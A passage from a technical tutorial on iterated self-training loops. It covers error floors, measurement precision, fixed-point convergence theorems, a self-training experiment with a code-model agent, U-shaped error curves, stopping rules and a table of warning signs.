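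Points on the plot's diagonal are rounds that leave the error unchanged, and points below it are rounds that reduce the error. The fitted line crosses the diagonal at the error floor, 0.036/(1 − 0.6) = 0.09. This is the total error rate, including the Bayes error.

Any two points determine a line, so only the third row tests the recursion. It fits the line, since 0.6 × 0.1224 + 0.036 = 0.10944. The line predicts an error of 0.1017 after one more round, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. All further rounds together, including that one, could remove only 1.9 points. The operator can weigh these gains against the cost of retraining.

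### How precise the measurements are

An error rate e measured on n random examples has a standard error of √(e(1−e)/n). With e = 0.20 and n = 1,000, this is about 1.3 percentage points, so the true error could easily be anywhere from 17.5 to 22.5 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labelled examples.

At 40 per cent coverage, only about 400 of the 1,000 held-out predictions are accepted at the threshold. If 8 per cent of those are wrong, the standard error of the measured error rate is 1.4 percentage points.

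Small groups can still be informative if their error changes a lot. In the accessory example, where the mistake spread, the overall error rose by only a point per round, which a test on 1,000 advertisements could miss. The error on accessories rose from 60 to 95 per cent over the same rounds. About 100 of the held-out advertisements would be for accessories, so the standard error for that group would be at most 5 points and the rise would be obvious. The operator would have to think of checking accessories separately, but reading the model's confident mistakes would probably suggest it.

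#### Comparing models on the same examples

Testing teacher and student on the same held-out examples makes small changes easier to detect, because the examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. With b again for the share that the student corrects and h for the share it newly gets wrong, the fall of b − h has a standard error of

√((b + h − (b−h)²)/n)

Suppose the teacher and student are tested on the same 1,000 examples, and the student corrects 35 of the teacher's errors but makes 15 new ones. The error rate falls by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7, so the improvement is probably real. If each model had its own test set of 1,000 examples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, and a fall of 2 points could easily be chance.

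Estimating λ takes many more labels, because it is a ratio of two such differences. In the series above, the error falls by 3.6 points and then by 2.16. If 6 per cent of the held-out examples change between right and wrong in each round, each fall has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the two measured falls are off by that much in opposite directions, the estimate of λ could be as low as 0.32 or as high as 1.03. With 10,000 held-out labels, those limits are 0.50 and 0.72.

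Using the same test set every round also protects the estimate of the slope, λ, when the held-out examples happen to be slightly harder than usual. If every measured error is a point too high, the estimated floor is also a point too high, but λ stays the same.

The slope is meaningful only while the error is changing by more than the measurement noise. Once a run has settled, the points cluster closely around the error floor, and a line fitted to them mostly reflects that noise.

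Choosing the round with the lowest measured error also makes that measurement biased downwards. If 20 models all had a true error of 20 per cent and each had its own test set of 1,000 examples, the lowest measured error would be about 17.6 per cent on average. The bias is smaller when similar models share a test set, but the final error rate should still be measured on a second held-out set that was not used to choose the round.

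None of these calculations includes the randomness of training. The operator can estimate it by repeating the whole run from different random starting points.

### A loop can settle on the wrong model

A run has reached a fixed point when another round would not change the model or the training set. The model may still be inaccurate. For example, a student that copies its teacher exactly reaches a fixed point in the first round, whatever the teacher's error.

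*Reciprocal Learning* (Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2024) gives conditions under which a loop reaches a fixed point. The title refers to any method that repeatedly fits a model to a training sample and then changes the sample according to the model. Self-training is one such method, and active learning, in which the model chooses examples for a person to label, is another.

Their theorem describes a run by its current parameters and its current training sample. Take two runs and let D be the distance between their parameters plus the Wasserstein distance between their samples. One round then has the following effect:

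1. Each run changes its sample. The new samples are at most LD apart, where L measures how sensitive the choice of examples and labels is to the previous model and sample.
2. Each run fits a model to its new sample. The new parameters are at most (β/γ)LD apart. Here β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have.
3. The total distance between the runs is now at most L(1 + β/γ)D.

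If L(1 + β/γ) is below 1, any two runs get closer every round. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one fixed point, and every run approaches it geometrically. With β/γ = 4, L has to be below 0.2, and at L = 0.1 the distance between two runs at least halves every round. Rodemann and colleagues state this convergence result for L(1 + β/γ) up to and including 1, but their proof works only if it is below 1.

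They show that, for two-class self-training, L is finite if the loop uses soft labels and either selects examples partly at random or adds a penalty that makes the selection change smoothly. Hard labels can break this condition, because a tiny change in the model can flip a label. The operator still has to check that L is small enough. The theorem also needs a loss with γ above zero, which rules out multilayer neural networks.

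Rodemann and colleagues prove that a loop converges only if it removes examples as well as adding them. Their definition of convergence includes the size of the sample, which keeps growing if the loop only adds examples, so the model itself may still settle.

#### Stable but not necessarily accurate

Rodemann and colleagues also prove that the final model is close to one with the lowest loss on a sample that the loop itself produces, pseudo-labels included. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, point out that this does not show how well the model performs on new data. They add that the limit is the same for every starting sample.

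That independence from the starting sample is a serious drawback if the true labels appear only there. Suppose we reverse all the starting labels, so that bicycles are labelled "other" and everything else is labelled "bicycle". A loop with a single fixed point ends with the same model whether or not the labels are reversed, and that model cannot be right under both labellings. The contraction that makes the run stable also erases what the true labels contributed. If the true labels stay in the training set throughout, they help determine the fixed point, and reversing them can change the final model.

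### Ten rounds with a software agent

Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, prove a similar theorem for a language model that generates its own training data by attempting tasks. Their loop keeps records of successful attempts and trains the next model on them, together with a fixed set of other examples. It contracts if

(1−ρ) × L_fit × L_collect < 1

where ρ is the share of fixed examples in the training data. L_fit measures how much the model changes when its training data change, and L_collect measures how much the newly collected data change when the model does. L_collect may be large when success is rare, because a small change in the model can then greatly alter which attempts succeed.

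The training set contains the last K collections of successful attempts, so the theorem guarantees contraction only over K rounds, the time it takes to replace all the old data. In a loop that retains several rounds of data, the next error may depend on more than the last one, so the points on the plot of successive errors need not lie on a line.

If q is the product in the condition and each round also introduces an error of at most η, the data eventually stay within η/(1−q) of the fixed point. This bound has the same form as the error floor, but it limits distance from the fixed point, not from the truth. Ng and Dodgson state that a model and data set can be stable together and still fail at the task.

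The experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming, as an agent that cleaned up a file system. An attempt succeeded if it deleted at least 5 per cent of the disposable files, left the protected files intact and kept the system usable. Unlike in ordinary pseudo-labelling, an external check decided which attempts counted as successes. Each round trained a small set of additional weights from scratch on 500 fixed examples and the last three collections of about 1,000 examples each.

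Ng and Dodgson compared two ways of weighting the training text, each with and without a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The standard way gives every word or word fragment equal weight. The other gives more weight to those that the model already considers likely. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on 200 test tasks for runs from three starting data sets.

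| Training method | Round 6 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.2 | all runs stopped earlier |
| Equal weights and penalty | 3.0 | all runs stopped earlier |
| More weight on likely text | 22.2 | 40.8, in the two runs that continued |
| More weight on likely text, and penalty | 61.5 | 92.3 |

The runs with equal weights stopped between rounds 6 and 8 because the agents no longer succeeded often enough to supply training data. All the methods trained on verified successes, so correct training examples alone did not prevent failure.

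A decline can also be sudden. One run that gave more weight to likely text succeeded on all 200 test tasks in round 5 and on none in round 6. An operator who had saved only the latest model would have lost the round 5 model.

A model could fail even when its training data were useful. Ng and Dodgson retrained on the data that had produced the 22.2 per cent average in round 6, this time with the penalty added, and the average rose to 66.8 per cent. When a run gets worse, it is therefore worth trying another training method on the same data before discarding them.

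Runs could also succeed without their training data settling. Three runs switched to the most successful method in round 3. By round 9 they averaged 85.5 per cent, against 85.8 for runs that had used this method throughout. The average distance between the two groups' training data had grown from 0.561 at the switch to 0.590 after three rounds and 0.628 after six. If the method had been pulling both groups towards the same data, this distance would have shrunk. These results, from one model and one kind of task, show that runs can perform almost equally well while their training data grows further apart.

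### When the error falls and then rises

Even in a smooth run, error can fall and then rise. In Wu and colleagues' regression model, this U-shaped error is the sum of two terms with explicit formulas.

The model has more parameters than examples (1+τ per example in each round). Inputs have variance s in one direction and a smaller variance of 1 in every other direction. The true signal lies along the high-variance direction. The original labels contain noise of variance σ².

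Each round's fresh inputs span only part of the parameter space, and the student loses whatever lies outside that part. The signal lies along the high-variance direction, which a batch of inputs almost always covers well, so the student keeps an average share s/(s+τ) of it. Noise is spread over all directions, so the student loses a much larger share of it.

For a signal of length 1, lost signal contributes

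B(t) = s(1 − (s/(s+τ))ᵗ⁺¹)²

which grows towards s. The random error is

V(t) = V(t−1)/(1+τ) + τs²ᵗ⁺¹/(s+τ)²ᵗ⁺²

starting from V(0) = σ²/τ + τs/(s+τ)². The second term in V(t) is the random error that the round adds, because every batch covers a different part of the space.

In this example, s = 9, τ = 1 and σ² = 4, so each round keeps 90 per cent of the signal on average but halves the existing random error. The errors in the table are average squared errors, not shares of wrong labels. The last column shows what a line fitted to the first three totals predicts.

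| Round | Lost signal | Random error | Total | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 4.09 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 2.12 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.34 | 1.85 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 2.18 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 0.03 | 4.27 | 1.37 |

The error reaches its minimum of 1.67 at round 3, then rises towards 9, the error of a model that predicts zero for every input. The fitted line has a slope of 0.38 and crosses the diagonal at 1.37, so extrapolating from it would wrongly predict fast convergence to an error of 1.37.

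You can't predict the next round's error from the current total alone, because that total can consist mostly of noise or mostly of lost signal. Over more rounds, an error of 1.78 is followed by 1.67 while the error is falling, but an error of 1.85 is followed by 2.18 once it is rising.

If inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and noise fade at the same rate, so the error either falls throughout or rises throughout. A U-shaped error curve requires the two rates to differ.

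Wu and colleagues saw a similar curve with a deep network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They gave random wrong labels to 40 per cent of the first 10,000 training images, then trained each student from scratch on a fresh set of images labelled by its teacher. The test error fell from 47.7 to 43.6 per cent after two rounds, then rose to 45.0. When 80 per cent of the initial labels were wrong, the error fell through all four rounds, as the theory predicts for a run with more noise to remove. The 1.4-point rise is small, so repeated runs would help establish which round is best.

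### Rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is to save the model from every round, continue for a few rounds past the apparent minimum in held-out error, and keep the model with the lowest error. If the best models' errors differ by less than the paired standard error, the earliest of them is a reasonable choice because it took the least compute. The extra rounds guard against stopping because of one unlucky measurement, and the saved models make it possible to return to an earlier one if a later round collapses.

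#### Estimating the best round without held-out labels

Wu and colleagues propose a criterion for their regression model that needs only the original training labels. A direct comparison with those labels would be too favourable, because the first model fitted their noise and its successors inherited some of it. The criterion, called iterated generalised cross-validation, corrects for this:

1. Take an original training example. Subtract the first model's prediction from its label to get the residual u₀, and the round-t model's prediction to get uₜ.
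2. Calculate how strongly the predictions on the training examples respond to changes in those examples' own labels. Write a₀ for the average response in the first model and aₜ for the average response in round t.
3. Replace uₜ with uₜ + u₀aₜ/(1−a₀).
4. Square the corrected residuals and average them over the training examples. Stop at the round with the lowest average.

In round 0, the correction divides each residual by 1−a₀, which is ordinary generalised cross-validation. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true error plus σ² as the numbers of examples and parameters grow. Since σ² is the same in every round, it does not affect which round looks best.

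The proof assumes linear regression, Gaussian inputs and a new, independent batch in every round. Under these assumptions, the responses in step 2 have an exact formula. A network that repeatedly labels the same pool of photographs meets none of these conditions, so its operator still needs held-out labels.

#### Limiting the possible damage

Rodemann and Bailie instead bound how far a model's loss on new data can exceed its loss on the training sample, without assuming anything about the quality of the pseudo-labels. The bound covers the sampling error in the original data and the largest change the loop could have made to the sample since then. It holds for all rounds at once, so checking it repeatedly does not weaken the guarantee.

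In their example, a classifier predicts pipeline failures from two measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It starts with n true labels and adds one pseudo-label per round. They assume that its rule for selecting and labelling examples is smooth enough for their theorem. With 95 per cent probability, the gap after T rounds is at most

(2/√5)(12 ln(160)/n)^(1/3) + (2√15/5)(1 − ((n−1)/n)ᵀ)

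With n = 10,000, the initial sampling term is 0.163. After 100 rounds, the other term adds 0.015. To keep the gap at or below 0.2, the loop must stop after 239 pseudo-labels, about 2.4 per cent of the number of true labels. The gap is measured in logistic loss, where a model that always gives each class a probability of one half scores 0.69.

This rule is of little use when true labels are scarce. With n = 100, the initial term alone is 0.76 before any pseudo-labels are added, and lowering it to 0.2 takes about 5,450 true labels.

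Rodemann and Bailie also give a version that uses the observed run. It limits the loss on new data, above the lowest loss the model class can reach, by

(current model's loss on the original labels) − (first model's loss on them) + a sampling allowance

This bound does not require a smooth selection rule, and it can fall between rounds if the loop corrects some of its own drift. But the first model minimises the loss on the original labels, so the difference can never be negative and the bound is lowest before any pseudo-labelling. The other bound has the same limitation when its gap is added to the training loss, because the allowance for changes to the sample always offsets any apparent gain. Both bounds can indicate that a run may have moved too far from trusted data, but neither can show the round at which pseudo-labelling has helped most.

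### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and the share of wrong accepted labels both rise | Confident mistakes are spreading | Read the confident mistakes on held-out examples and look for a common pattern |
| Overall error is steady but one class gets worse | Corrections elsewhere hide a systematic mistake | Compare old and new predictions within that class |
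| Agreement rises but held-out error does not fall | The models are reinforcing shared mistakes | Buy true labels for some examples on which the models agree |
| The model stops changing at a high error | It has reached a poor fixed point | Estimate the Bayes error, then try better inputs or more true labels |
| The estimated λ changes greatly when one round is left out | Measurement noise, or a run that is not linear | Use a larger held-out set and repeat the run |
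| Similar errors lead to an improvement early on and a deterioration later | The run has passed its best round | Return to the saved model with the lowest held-out error |
| Very few new examples pass selection | The model rarely succeeds, or the rule is too strict | Try another training method on the saved data |
| Error falls, but a control without pseudo-labels does equally well | Extra training caused the gain | Match the number of updates and compare the models on the same examples |
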